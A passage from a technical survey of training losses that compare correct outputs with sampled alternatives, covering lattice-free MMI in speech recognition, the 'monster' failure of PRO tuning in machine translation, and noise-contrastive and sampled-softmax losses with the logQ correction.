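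- A penalty on output size subtracts 0.00025 times the sum of the squared outputs at each frame. Unlike MMI, the penalty changes if all the outputs at a frame shift together. Raising 7,115 outputs from 0 to 1, for example, costs about 1.8.
- A "leaky" hidden Markov model (the system of states and transitions behind the graph) lets a path jump from any state to any other at each frame. The probability of a jump is 0.1 times the probability of starting in the new state, so the model gradually forgets the preceding sounds.

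They tried every combination on the 300 hours and measured the word error rate on a standard set of telephone calls:

| Cross-entropy layer | Output penalty | Leaky model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 16.8% |
| yes | no | no | 15.9% |
| no | yes | no | 15.9% |
| no | no | yes | 16.4% |
| yes | yes | no | 15.7% |
| yes | no | yes | 15.7% |
| no | yes | yes | 15.8% |
| yes | yes | yes | 15.6% |

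The three regularisers gained 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 points separately, which adds up to 2.2, but only 1.2 points together. Povey and colleagues describe the gains as largely additive, which seems generous. The overlap suggests that the regularisers partly fix the same problem. Cross-entropy had no special role here, because the output penalty worked equally well on its own.

The first row supports the sparseness explanation. A network trained on frame cross-entropy had an error of 18.2% on the same test. Further training on lattices with state-level minimum Bayes risk (sMBR), a relative of minimum phone error that counts correct states, reduced this to 16.9%. Lattice-free MMI matched that without regularisation, whereas Wiesler and colleagues' unsmoothed networks had deteriorated within a few passes. But the networks differed in size and layout, and a final error rate can't show whether the network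 had been better earlier in training.

Cross-entropy, however, acts here on a separate layer, unlike in ordinary frame smoothing, and can affect the recogniser's scores only through the lower layers that both outputs share. It still reduced the error by 0.9 points, so at least some of its benefit must come from something other than constraining unseen outputs, perhaps from better internal features. The leaky model helped least, although it is the only one of the three that adds alternatives, because its jumps allow phone sequences that the language model excludes.

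Lattices also remained useful after lattice-free training. A slightly larger network with all three regularisers reached 15.5%, and further sMBR training on word lattices lowered this to 15.1%. Early results suggested that lattice-free training was more sensitive than the older methods to mistakes in the transcripts, and summing over more alternatives does not help when the transcript in the numerator is wrong.

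### Silence takes over again

Michel and colleagues compared lattice-based and lattice-free training more directly, using the same unigram word model for both. They kept whole utterances and the usual three states per phone, which made the graph for Switchboard much larger, with 185,000 states and 660,000 transitions. To fit the computation into memory, they stored the forward pass only at intervals and recomputed the rest when needed. Both kinds of training started from a network already trained with cross-entropy.

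Silence spread only in the lattice-free runs that used a low acoustic scale, as is usual with lattices, and errors rose as it spread. At a scale of 0.1 the error reached 26.0%, compared with 14.4% for the starting network. A scale of 0.2 gave 14.7%, and setting all scales to 1 gave 14.2%. The language model scale hardly mattered. Povey and colleagues used no acoustic scaling, which may be why they did not report this problem.

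Missing competitors cannot explain this rise in silence, because the sum covered every word sequence the lexicon allowed. Michel and colleagues attribute it to word boundaries that are free to move. A lattice leaves out competitors, but it also fixes the start and end of each word, so silence cannot spread into the neighbouring words. Povey and colleagues kept a looser form of this constraint by letting a phone in the correct path begin or end at most 50 milliseconds from its place in an earlier alignment.

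*Why does CTC result in peaky behavior?* (Zeyer, Schlüter and Ney, 2021) shows how free boundaries can favour silence. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a loss that raises the total probability of all alignments of the correct transcript. It uses a softmax over all labels at each frame, so its normaliser is full. Suppose the transcript of a five-frame recording is a single sound, with optional silence before and after it. The 15 possible alignments contain 40 silence labels and 35 sound labels. An untrained network treats all 15 alignments as equally likely, so the first training step slightly favours silence. Alignments with more silence then gain weight, and the next step favours silence further. If the model ignores the recording and learns only how common each label is, silence ends up with a probability of 0.72.

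A network that does use the recording can fail too. In a 16-frame example, half the frames clearly contained the sound, and suitable parameters would have given no errors. But a simple network trained from a uniform start gave silence a probability above 0.88 at every frame, so it never recognised the sound. The network learned the correct alignment when Zeyer and colleagues divided each label's probability by its average over the recording, which removes the advantage of a common label.

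A low acoustic scale could recreate some of this in a trained network. At a scale of 0.1, a state a thousand times as probable as another counts only twice as much, so the number of alignments matters more than the sound. This fits what Michel and colleagues saw but does not prove the explanation, because MMI also has a denominator that can lower the probability of silence, and Zeyer and colleagues note that lattice-free MMI does not necessarily behave like CTC.

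With the scales corrected, these were the final word error rates. The second corpus, Quaero, consists of broadcast news and podcasts:

| Training criterion | Switchboard | Quaero, evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Frame cross-entropy | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| MMI, unigram lattices | 15.2% | 10.3% |
| MMI, lattices with the best language model | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| MMI, lattice-free, unigram | 14.2% | 10.3% |
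| sMBR, lattices with the best language model | 13.9% | 10.0% |
| sMBR, lattice-free, unigram | 14.3% | 10.4% |

Under the same unigram model, removing the lattices gained a full point on Switchboard and nothing on Quaero. If missing competitors were the main problem, one would expect a gain on both. The Switchboard gain may not be due to coverage alone, because the best lattice-free run also dropped the usual acoustic scaling. Lattices with a better language model did about as well as the full sum, and with sMBR they did better. The same research group continued to use lattices for sMBR, which lowered the error on clean read speech from 4.4% to 3.8% in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*.

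### The same alternatives under another criterion

Weng and Yu (2018), in *A Comparison of Lattice-Free Discriminative Training Criteria*, kept the denominator graph fixed and changed the criterion. On 300 hours of Switchboard, lattice-free MMI reached a word error rate of 14.2%. Lattice-free sMBR, which raises the expected number of correct frames, diverged after a few tens of training steps when correct silence frames were counted in full.

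Weng and Yu then multiplied the credit for silence by a small factor. Training still diverged at 0.02. At 0.001 the network did not learn silence well enough and inserted too many words. The best factor, 0.013, gave an error of 15.8%. Doubling the weight on cross-entropy from 0.025 to 0.05 gave 16.0%, so more smoothing did not help.

Both criteria used the same graph, so missing alternatives cannot explain why only sMBR diverged. Weng and Yu leave the cause open. Starting from random parameters may have contributed, because an untrained network can get a lot of credit by predicting silence. When Michel and colleagues started from a trained network and varied the credit for silence between 1 and 0.001, the error stayed between 14.3% and 14.4%.

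Weng and Yu also improved MMI without adding any alternatives. The sum in the denominator already included every competitor, but boosted MMI gives more weight to paths with more errors. This change in weighting lowered the error from 14.2% to 13.6% with 300 hours of training data, and from 12.0% to 11.3% with 2,100 hours.

### Use in current systems

Most new recognisers use other losses. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of speech recognisers as a way to evaluate speech enhancement, lists CTC, transducers and attention-based encoder-decoders as the common approaches. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a system for more than 1,600 languages, with one version trained with CTC and another that uses a decoder like a language model's. These approaches normalise over all labels at each step, so they do not need a separate set of competitors.

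Lattice-free MMI is still used where transcribed speech is scarce. Klejch, Lamb and Bell (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Building ASR Models for Low-Resource Languages*, used it for Scottish Gaelic and reached an average error of 12.8%, compared with 19.0% for their best fine-tuned version of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual recogniser. Most of the improvement came from pretrained speech features and extra data, since the same loss with conventional features gave 28.4%. Memory still limited the sum in the denominator. When they replaced letters with longer word pieces, they had to shorten the context of the denominator's language model to a single preceding unit to make the graph fit.

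El Hajal, Hermann and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion to Improve ASR on Dysarthric Speech*, trained lattice-free MMI models to recognise speech impaired by a motor disorder. The error on sentences was 15.9% after software had made the recordings sound more like typical speech, while a small fine-tuned Whisper model's lowest error across all versions of the recordings was 29.6%. However, the comparison favours the older lattice-free MMI method, because only that system had a separate language model, trained on the sentences in the corpus.

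## Statistical machine translation: ranking pairs and the very long bad examples

Speech researchers usually built their lattices once or twice, so the alternatives went out of date as the network changed. Machine translation researchers generated new alternatives in every round of training, which should have prevented this. One of their methods, pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), still failed badly on long sentences because it selected the least useful comparisons from the many available. Hopkins and May introduced PRO in *Tuning as Ranking* (2011). It is an early form of learning from preference pairs, but it ranks the two translations in each pair by an automatic measure of quality rather than by human judgment.

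### Tuning a translation system

The statistical systems of the time built translations from phrases or grammar rules learned from translated text. For each candidate translation, they computed a set of features, such as its log-probability under a language model and its number of words. The candidate's score was a weighted sum, s = w · x, where x holds the features and w the weights. Tuning, the last stage of training, set the weights using one or two thousand sentences and their human translations. A basic system had 15 to 20 weights, and larger ones had hundreds or thousands.

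BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, calculates the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a human translation. It takes the geometric mean of these four shares and multiplies it by a penalty if the output as a whole is too short. BLEU+1 scores single sentences and adds one to the counts, so that a sentence with no matching four-word sequence does not score zero. All scores below range from 0 to 100.

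Minimum error rate training (MERT), the standard tuning method, looks for the weights whose top-scoring translations get the highest BLEU. It no longer works well with more than a few dozen features. The margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA) handles thousands by adjusting the weights one sentence at a time, but few groups had adopted it. Hopkins and May attributed this to its complexity.

PRO needs only an ordinary classifier. In an example from Hopkins and May, the French sentence "il ne va pas" has the candidates "he goes not", with features (2, 4), and "she not go", with features (6, 1). The first is better, so the weights w should give it the higher score. This means that w · (−4, 3) should be positive, where (−4, 3) is the first candidate's features minus the second's. With weights (−2, 1), for instance, this product, the margin, is 11. With the logistic classifier that Hopkins and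 May used, the loss for a pair with margin m is again log(1 + exp(−m)).

The method repeats these steps for up to 30 rounds:

1. Translate every tuning sentence with the current weights, keep the k best candidates (1,500 in Hopkins and May's experiments), and add them to the lists from all earlier rounds.
2. For each sentence, draw 5,000 random pairs from the accumulated candidates.
3. Discard the pairs whose BLEU+1 scores differ by less than 5 points.
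4. Of the remaining pairs, accept the 50 with the largest differences.
5. Train the ranker on the accepted pairs from all sentences, and use the result to update the weights.

Using all the pairs would have meant billions of training examples. Even a single list of 1,000 candidates contains about half a million pairs, and 50 pairs are only 0.01% of those. Hopkins and May favoured large differences because they cared more about ranking good translations above bad ones than about fine distinctions. They found the settings by trial and error on one Urdu–English system and kept them for all other experiments. To steady the process, they moved the weights only a tenth of the way towards the ranker's solution in each round. PRO performed about as well as MERT and MIRA, or better, on three language pairs. It also looked stable, as the standard deviation of its test score over five repetitions of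 one experiment was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for MERT.

### How the long negatives took over

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013), in *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, came across the failure by accident. A year earlier, in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations* (2012), they had studied PRO's tendency to produce translations that are slightly too short, and they wondered whether tuning on longer sentences would reduce it. They tuned an Arabic–English system on the longer half of its tuning set, and PRO's test score dropped by three BLEU points. The accepted pairs show what happened:

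| Round | Worse translation, words | Better translation, words | Human translation, words | Worse translation, BLEU+1 | Better translation, BLEU+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 52.5 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 261.0 | 46.4 | 53.4 | 2.19 | 52.4 |
| 25 | 229.0 | 47.9 | 52.5 | 2.81 | 52.2 |

In the first round the better translations were slightly longer than the worse ones, so the ranker learned that longer is better. The averages suggest that the first lists contained few candidates of unusual length. Much longer translations were therefore unseen outputs, and nothing in the comparisons limited how far the ranker could go. It overshot, and the next searches returned huge, worthless translations, the "monsters" of the title. (A difference of 0.6 words seems a small cause for such an effect, and Nakov and colleagues left a closer study of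 the mechanism for later.)

One of the tuning sentences means that there is strength in unity and weakness in division. After the third round, the system translated it as a long string consisting mostly of "the", "of" and "that". After the fourth, the output was a jumble of unrelated phrases about Pearl Harbor, tourism income and an EU ambassador, some of them repeated several times. Nakov and colleagues thought the first output might still be somewhat useful as a negative example, but the second was clearly unsuitable.

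The largest-difference rule kept new lists from correcting the overshoot. Without it, once the long translations were in the alternative set, the next round could have lowered their scores and then returned to finer distinctions. A few bad candidates are enough to prevent this. If 1% of a sentence's candidates are worthless, about 99 of the 5,000 random pairs will combine a worthless candidate with an ordinary one. Those pairs have the largest differences in BLEU+1, so they fill all 50 places. PRO also keeps all its earlier lists, so the bad candidates remain. Even if only one list in 25 were bad, it would supply 4% of the candidates, and about 384 of the 5,000 pairs would combine a bad candidate with an ordinary one.

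The ranker learns very little from such pairs. Any weights that score a 261-word jumble far below a decent 46-word translation order the pair correctly and bring its loss close to zero. These pairs contain almost no information about how to choose between two plausible translations of normal length. Nakov and colleagues say that PRO in effect has to learn from the positive examples alone.

The BLEU score on the tuning set fluctuated from round to round and settled at an arbitrary value. By default, PRO averages its weights over the rounds, which gave a mediocre result. Picking the best round would not have helped either, since no round beat the initial weights in the run that Nakov and colleagues plotted. The problem affected Spanish–English as well as Arabic. Tuning on the longer half of the Spanish–English sentences gave a BLEU score of 27.1 with PRO and 29.6 with MERT.

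### Why MERT and MIRA did not fail

Nakov and colleagues tuned the same Arabic–English system with all three methods on the same long sentences. They also swapped the quality measures of PRO and MIRA, since MIRA normally uses a version of BLEU that scores each sentence together with a running record of recent translations.

| Method | Quality measure used in tuning | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | BLEU+1 | 44.57 |
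| PRO | BLEU+1, corrected for its bias towards short output | 45.71 |
| PRO | MIRA's measure | 21.35 |
| PRO, starting from MERT's weights | BLEU+1 | 47.55 |
| MIRA | its own measure | 47.80 |
| MIRA | BLEU+1 | 47.59 |
| MERT | BLEU of the whole tuning set | 47.53 |

MIRA did well with PRO's measure, BLEU+1, and PRO did even worse with MIRA's, so BLEU+1 cannot have caused the failure. Keeping old lists cannot be the whole cause, because MERT and the batch version of MIRA in these tests also keep them.

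In the fourth row, PRO started from MERT's weights, never generated the long translations, and produced a good system with the same loss and selection rule. The pair loss is convex for a given set of pairs, so the ranker cannot get stuck in a false minimum. The starting weights therefore matter mainly through the first lists they produce.

MERT evaluates weights by the BLEU score of the translations they rank first in each list, so weights that favour a worthless candidate get a poor score at once. Cherry and Foster's *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation* describes how MIRA, unlike PRO, compares a "hope" candidate, which has the highest sum of model score and BLEU, with a "fear" candidate, whose model score exceeds its BLEU by the most. A 261-word jumble is the fear candidate only as long as the model scores it highly. Once its score has fallen, another candidate replaces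 it.

PRO's selection rule uses only BLEU+1 and ignores the model's scores, so it keeps choosing candidates that the system may no longer be at risk of producing. Cherry and Foster had noted a related weakness, which is that PRO gets credit for each pair it orders correctly, although some pairs are more relevant than others to the final BLEU score.

### Choosing comparable pairs

The remedies that Nakov and colleagues tried change the choice of pairs but not the loss. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the length of the negatives, which comes from the last round of the worst run. The last column shows the test score after tuning on the full set, which has sentences of all lengths and on which ordinary PRO did not fail.

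| Rule for choosing pairs | Test BLEU | Standard deviation | Negatives, words | Test BLEU, full tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRO | 44.70 | 0.266 | 229.0 | 47.80 |
| Lengths differ by at most 5 | 48.09 | 0.021 | 47.0 | 47.73 |
| BLEU+1 scores differ by at most 10 | 47.94 | 0.165 | 49.6 | 47.77 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 2 standard deviations | 48.05 | 0.119 | 47.2 | 47.47 |
| No BLEU+1 outliers beyond 3 standard deviations | 47.12 | 1.348 | 168.0 | 47.53 |
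| Random acceptance | 47.87 | 0.147 | 48.5 | 47.59 |

The cap on length differences gave the best score, and its scores varied about a thirteenth as much between runs as ordinary PRO's. Nakov and colleagues recommend it as the default. On the full tuning set, it lowered the score by 0.07 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

The cap removes every comparison between a very long translation and one of normal length, so no accepted pair penalises extreme length. Even so, the very long translations did not appear, probably because two candidates of nearly equal length barely change the weight on the word count. In the last round the positives averaged 46.8 words and the negatives 47.0, so the ranker had to use the other features to separate them.

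The outlier filters are less reliable because they depend on the pool they are meant to clean. Nakov and colleagues warn that such a filter stops working when bad candidates become the norm. It can fail even while they are a small minority. If a share q of the candidates all have the same very low score and the rest all have the same normal one, the bad candidates lie √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations from the average. A cutoff of three standard deviations therefore misses them once they make up 10% of the pool, and a cutoff of two misses them once they make up 20%. In these experiments, the stricter filter kept the long translations out, while the looser one let them in and its results varied widely between runs.

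Random acceptance picks 50 of the sampled pairs at random. For this test, Nakov and colleagues also dropped the 5-point minimum. If 1% of the candidates are worthless, about one of the 50 accepted pairs, rather than all 50, will combine a worthless candidate with an ordinary one. But in many of the other pairs, the two candidates differ only slightly. The average difference in BLEU+1 was about 5 points in the last round, compared with 15 under the length cap. Nakov and colleagues blame this weaker contrast for the lower score on the full tuning set, 47.59 compared with 47.80.

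As with lattices in speech recognition, extra competitors help only if they resemble mistakes the system is likely to make. PRO had many competitors generated by the current model, but its results improved when training skipped the worst of them and instead compared translations of similar length or quality. How to choose pairs has since become a question in the preference training of language models too.

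In *APRO*, Dreyer and Dong (2015) avoided selecting pairs by rearranging the sum over pairs so that a computer could rank all of them in little more time than it takes to sort the list. Extreme pairs remain in the sum but cannot displace the others. The loss is a squared hinge, so pairs with a margin of at least 1 stop affecting the weights. On six language pairs, the final scores were 0 to 0.6 points above those of PRO. They did not test the method on long sentences alone, so it is unclear whether it would have prevented the failure there.

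Dreyer and Dong's experiments confirm that PRO is sensitive to its settings. One English–Swedish run, in which the weights moved halfway to the ranker's solution each round, ended with a BLEU score of 7.9, while the other runs scored above 20. Cherry and Foster had also failed to find settings for the original sampler that worked well on all their language pairs. Dreyer and Dong also emptied the accumulated lists after ten rounds to remove bad early translations. This never lowered the final score and sometimes raised it, so at least some of the translations PRO keeps are unnecessary.

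### The opposite bias

When PRO does not produce very long translations, it tends to produce slightly short ones. In the 2012 experiments by Nakov and colleagues, tuning output was 95% to 98% as long as the human translations. This was largely due to the quality measure, since MIRA's output had the right length with its own measure but was 1% to 3% too short with BLEU+1.

BLEU+1 adds one to both the number of matching word sequences and the total number of sequences, as if the human translation contained an extra matching word. This raises the part of the score that rewards matches, but the penalty for short output still uses the original length, so a short translation loses relatively less than it would under BLEU. Nakov and colleagues corrected this by also adding one word to the human translation's length in the penalty. If the human translation has ten words, an output of ten words then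 loses about 10% of its score, and an output of eleven loses nothing for its length.

On one set of translated talks, this correction raised the length of the tuning output from 95% to 99% of the human translations, and the test score from 26.45 to 27.10. On two other test sets the gains were 0.20 and 0.04 points. Researchers also call this adjustment of counts smoothing, but it has little in common with smoothing a discriminative loss, because it changes the measure used to rank translations and adds no likelihood term. When Nakov and colleagues applied a similar correction to the long sentences, PRO's score rose by about a point, but the very long negatives remained.

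Tuning on longer sentences, the idea that had exposed the failure, worked once the choice of pairs was repaired. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, again tuned an Arabic–English system on the longer half of its tuning sentences, this time with the repaired PRO. With one human translation per sentence, the test score was 29.51, compared with 28.88 for the full tuning set, and the output grew from 93% to 97% of the human translation's length. Correcting BLEU+1 and tuning on all the sentences gave almost the same score, 29.43.

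## Word prediction with sampled negatives: when a small set is enough

PRO had plenty of candidate translations to compare but failed because its selection rule favoured worthless ones. Alternatives can be chosen more systematically for a model that predicts single words. Its possible outputs form a fixed vocabulary, so researchers can draw random alternatives, called negatives, from a distribution q that they choose. Because they know q, they can work out how the sampling distorts the learned scores and correct for it in the loss. With this correction and unlimited data, one negative per training example is enough to learn the right probabilities. When data is limited, the results depend heavily on how many negatives there are and how closely they resemble the model's likely mistakes.

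### Why large vocabularies led to sampling

A neural language model turns the preceding words, the context x, into a vector. It usually scores each word y by the dot product of this vector with a vector for the word. Computing the full normaliser requires the score of every word, so the computation grows in proportion to the vocabulary. Early neural models predicted whole words, and a language has hundreds of thousands of them. In 2003, Bengio and Senécal proposed scoring only a small sample of words at each step, as Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025) recount in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*. Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014) used a similar method in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* to train translation networks with very large vocabularies. These networks matched, and sometimes outperformed, networks with small vocabularies.

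Later language models predicted pieces of words instead of whole words, which shrank their vocabularies enough to make the full sum practical to compute. Search engines and recommender systems can't shrink their catalogues this way, and a catalogue can hold millions of items, so most recent work on sampled losses comes from search and recommendation. The mathematics is the same, with a user or search query in place of the context and an item or passage in place of the word.

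### The sampled losses

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) turns word prediction into a yes-or-no question. For each real word, training draws k noise words from q, and the model estimates how likely each of the k + 1 words is to be the real one. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, do not compute the normaliser at all. They treat its logarithm as one more parameter, c, which the model learns with the rest. The estimated probability that a word y is real is

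h(y) = exp(s(y) − c) / (exp(s(y) − c) + k·q(y))

The loss is the sum of −log h(y) for the real word and −log(1 − h(y)) for each noise word. Ordinary likelihood training would fail with a free c, because lowering c raises the likelihood without limit. In NCE, lowering c also raises h(y) for the noise words, which increases their terms in the loss.

Sampled softmax keeps the usual cross-entropy formula and estimates its sum from k negatives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sampled Softmax with Inverted Multi-Index*, write the loss as

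−log [ exp(s(y)) / (exp(s(y)) + sum over negatives n of exp(s(n) − log(k·q(n)))) ]

Subtracting log(k·q(n)) from the score divides the negative's term by k·q(n), the expected number of times that word appears in k draws. Common words are drawn more often than rare ones but count for less each time, so the estimate of the full sum is right on average.

A close relative, the ranking form of NCE, subtracts log q from the score of every candidate, including the right word:

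−log [ exp(s(y) − log q(y)) / sum over all k + 1 candidates of exp(s − log q) ]

Researchers who build recommender systems call this subtraction the logQ correction.

Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013 to learn vectors for words, simplifies the yes-or-no loss by leaving out q. With σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), its negative sampling loss is

−log σ(s(y)) − sum over negatives n of log σ(−s(n))

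The score s is the dot product of two word vectors. Word2vec draws its negatives in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4.

### Why rare words come out too high

Suppose a model sees two candidates, a and b, and has to tell which one came from the text and which one from q. Either a is real and b is the negative, which happens with probability p(a|x)·q(b), or the reverse, which happens with probability p(b|x)·q(a). The odds in favour of a are therefore

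[p(a|x)/q(a)] : [p(b|x)/q(b)]

Without a correction, the model can reproduce these odds only if its scores equal log p(y|x) − log q(y), plus a constant shared by all words in that context. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) shows that the same result holds with more candidates. A word that q rarely produces gets a high score because, when it appears among the candidates, it is probably the real word.

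Take a common word with a probability of 0.20 and a rare one with a probability of 0.10:

| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in this context, p | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Sampling rate, q | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Ratio p/q | 4 | 100 |
| Best score without correction, log p − log q | 1.39 | 4.61 |
| Best score with correction, log p | −1.61 | −2.30 |

The common word is twice as likely, but without the correction the scores favor the rare one by 25 to 1. Comparing s − log q instead of s during training restores the order. The adjusted scores become 1.39 and 4.61, and s itself settles at log p, up to the constant. After training, the model uses s alone. When q is uniform, log q is the same for every word and cancels, so the ranking form needs no correction.

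The same calculation for word2vec gives a best score of log p(y|x) − log q(y) − log k. If q is the plain word frequency, the first two terms are the pointwise mutual information (PMI), a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than by chance. Levy and Goldberg proved this in 2014. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) points out that their proof assumes vectors with at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real word vectors have a few hundred dimensions, so their dot products can only approximate PMI.

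PMI suits word2vec, which is meant to find related words rather than predict the next one. But PMI overrates rare words, and raising the sampling frequencies to the power of 3/4 reduces this. As *IMAGINATOR* (2023) explains, the power makes training sample rare words more often, which lowers their learned association with other words. If the sampling rates in the table were plain frequencies, raising them to that power would shrink the rare word's advantage from 25 to 1 to about 9 to 1, but the order would still be wrong for prediction.

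Training with the uncorrected loss does not lose information, since anyone who knows q can add log q back afterward. Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger (2016), in *PMI Matrix Approximations with Applications to Neural Language Modeling*, derived a language model from word2vec's loss and found that it predicted text slightly better than an NCE model. *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores* (2026) concludes that learning a different target on purpose is fine as long as one states it or knows how to undo it.

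### When the yes-or-no form goes wrong

Ma and Collins compared the ranking and yes-or-no forms of NCE, both with the correction. They found that the ranking form is consistent (its estimates converge to the true probabilities as the training data grow) if the model can represent those probabilities. For the yes-or-no form to be consistent, the normaliser must also be the same for every context.

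The counterexample has two contexts and two words. The true probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 in the first context and 1/2 each in the second. The model has two parameters. One sets exp(s) for the first word in the first context, and the other sets it for the remaining three combinations. Values of 1 and 3 reproduce the true probabilities exactly, with a normaliser of 4 in the first context and 6 in the second.

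The yes-or-no form classifies each word separately and has only one constant c for both contexts. Its exponentiated scores, divided by exp(c), have to match the probabilities themselves. The shared parameter would have to equal 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 at once, and it settles at their average, 7/12. In the first context, the odds between the two words are then 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, instead of 1 to 3. More data or more noise words would not correct this. The ranking form learns the right odds because it compares words only within a context, where the normaliser cancels.

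One could learn a separate constant for each context, but the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. When Mnih and Teh applied NCE to language models in 2012, they set all the constants to zero and reported that this worked well. Ma and Collins's experiments suggest why it might. They trained networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, newspaper text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and drew the negatives by word frequency. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 100 corresponds to guessing uniformly among 100 words.

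| Training loss | Small network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full softmax | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking, 200 negatives | 113.8 | 83.2 | 79.3 |
| Ranking, 1,600 negatives | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Yes-or-no, 200 negatives | 106.8 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Yes-or-no, 1,600 negatives | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Full softmax with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking, 1,600 negatives, with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |

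The yes-or-no form did better than the ranking form, despite its weaker guarantee. Ma and Collins conclude that these networks are flexible enough to keep their normalisers nearly constant. They then added a penalty on the squared logarithm of the normaliser, which pushes it towards 1 in every context. With the penalty, the ranking form matched or beat the yes-or-no form on the two larger networks.

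The penalty also improved the full softmax, which sums over every word. There are no unseen words to constrain in that case, so the penalty probably helps by reducing overfitting. The penalty on output size in lattice-free speech recognition, which also limits a shift common to all scores, may have helped for the same reason.

### What consistency promises

Ma and Collins's result holds for any number of negatives, even one. With a single negative, the ranking form is the pair loss log(1 + exp(−m)) with log q subtracted from both scores. So nearly the same loss can let a model degenerate in one setting and recover the exact probabilities in another.

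The difference is how the negative is chosen. In the four-output example at the start, the loss always compared A with B and was the same for both models. If training instead draws the wrong answer at random from B, C and D, the average loss is 0.19 for Model 1 and 2.27 for Model 2. Shifting the scores of A and B together now changes the loss, because C and D are sometimes drawn as negatives. The only shift that leaves the loss unchanged is one that adds the same amount to every output's score, and that doesn't change any probability.

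This works only if q gives every possible output some chance. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the extreme example of data that are all positive numbers and noise that is all negative numbers. We couldn't learn the distribution of the data from such noise, however much of it we sampled. Researchers have since applied noise-contrastive losses to preference datasets too, but these normally have one rejected answer per question, so almost every other answer is missing.

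With random negatives, the margin also has a finite best value. The same word can be the real one in one example and the negative in another, so a model that pushed the two scores infinitely far apart would sometimes incur an infinite loss. In the worked example, the best uncorrected margin is log 25, or about 3.2. But if training reuses a small fixed set of negatives instead of drawing new ones, a large network can memorise which candidates are real. The examples then become separable, and the margin can grow without limit.

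Consistency describes how a method behaves in the limit of unlimited data, not how quickly it approaches that limit. Gutmann and Hyvärinen calculate that a normalised model needs only a few noise samples if the noise has the same distribution as the data. With one noise sample per data point, the squared error of the estimates is twice that of maximum likelihood, and with ten it is 1.1 times. The noise rarely matches the data this closely. Gutmann and Hyvärinen warn that if the two are too different, telling them apart may be so easy that the model need not learn much.

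Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss All You Need?*, give a formula for the effect of q on sampled softmax. The variance of the estimate is the chi-squared divergence between the model's distribution p and q, divided by the number of negatives. The divergence is the sum of p²/q over all words, minus 1. In the worked example, the common word adds 0.8 to the sum and the rare word adds 10. Twenty negatives would usually miss the rare word, which holds 10% of the probability. If one did hit it, that draw would add five times the true normaliser to the estimate. The errors cancel over many steps, but each step is very noisy.

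### Twenty words out of ten thousand

Chen and colleagues tested sampled softmax with only 20 negatives, a tenth of the smallest number that Ma and Collins used. They trained small two-layer networks of two kinds, LSTMs (an older type that reads one word at a time) and transformers. These are the perplexities on the Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with a vocabulary of over 30,000:

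| How training draws the 20 words | Penn Treebank, LSTM | Penn Treebank, transformer | WikiText-2, LSTM | WikiText-2, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 160.0 | 181.6 | 211.5 | 259.5 |
| By word frequency | 139.8 | 166.4 | 171.7 | 218.4 |
| By an adaptive sampler | 117.8 | 147.3 | 132.3 | 180.9 |
| No sampling, full softmax | 109.2 | 143.8 | 123.3 | 180.8 |

All the sampled rows use the correction, so the differences between them come from the choice of q. The ideal q is the model's own current distribution, which would give sampled softmax the same average gradient as the full softmax, even with few negatives. But computing that distribution requires the full sum that sampling avoids. The adaptive sampler approximates the distribution by sorting the word vectors into groups. It picks a group according to how well the group's centre matches the context, then picks a word from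 that group at random.

The ideal negatives are therefore on-policy, as in the speech experiments, where a network did best with lattices it had generated itself. The adaptive sampler closed most of the gap to the full softmax, and nearly all of it on one of the four tests. Sampling by word frequency, which ignores the context, left a gap of 22 to 48 points. These networks are very small by current standards, and the gaps may not be the same size in larger ones.

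### Correcting for popularity

Recommender systems often train on many users at once and use the items chosen by other users in the batch as each user's negatives. These in-batch negatives require almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed their vectors. But popular items appear in many batches, so q roughly equals popularity, and an uncorrected loss should underrate popular items just as it underrates common words.

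Khrylchenko and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts the next item a user will choose. They used 256 negatives and two public datasets, MovieLens (film ratings) and Steam (computer games), training on earlier interactions and testing on later ones. The table gives the share of test interactions in which the right item was among the model's first 20 suggestions, averaged over five runs:

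| Negatives | LogQ correction | MovieLens | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-batch | none | 24.8% | 9.9% |
| In-batch | standard | 27.6% | 14.8% |
| In-batch | improved | 27.7% | 15.9% |
| Uniform | not needed | 26.1% | 17.7% |
| Full softmax | not needed | 26.4% | 16.9% |

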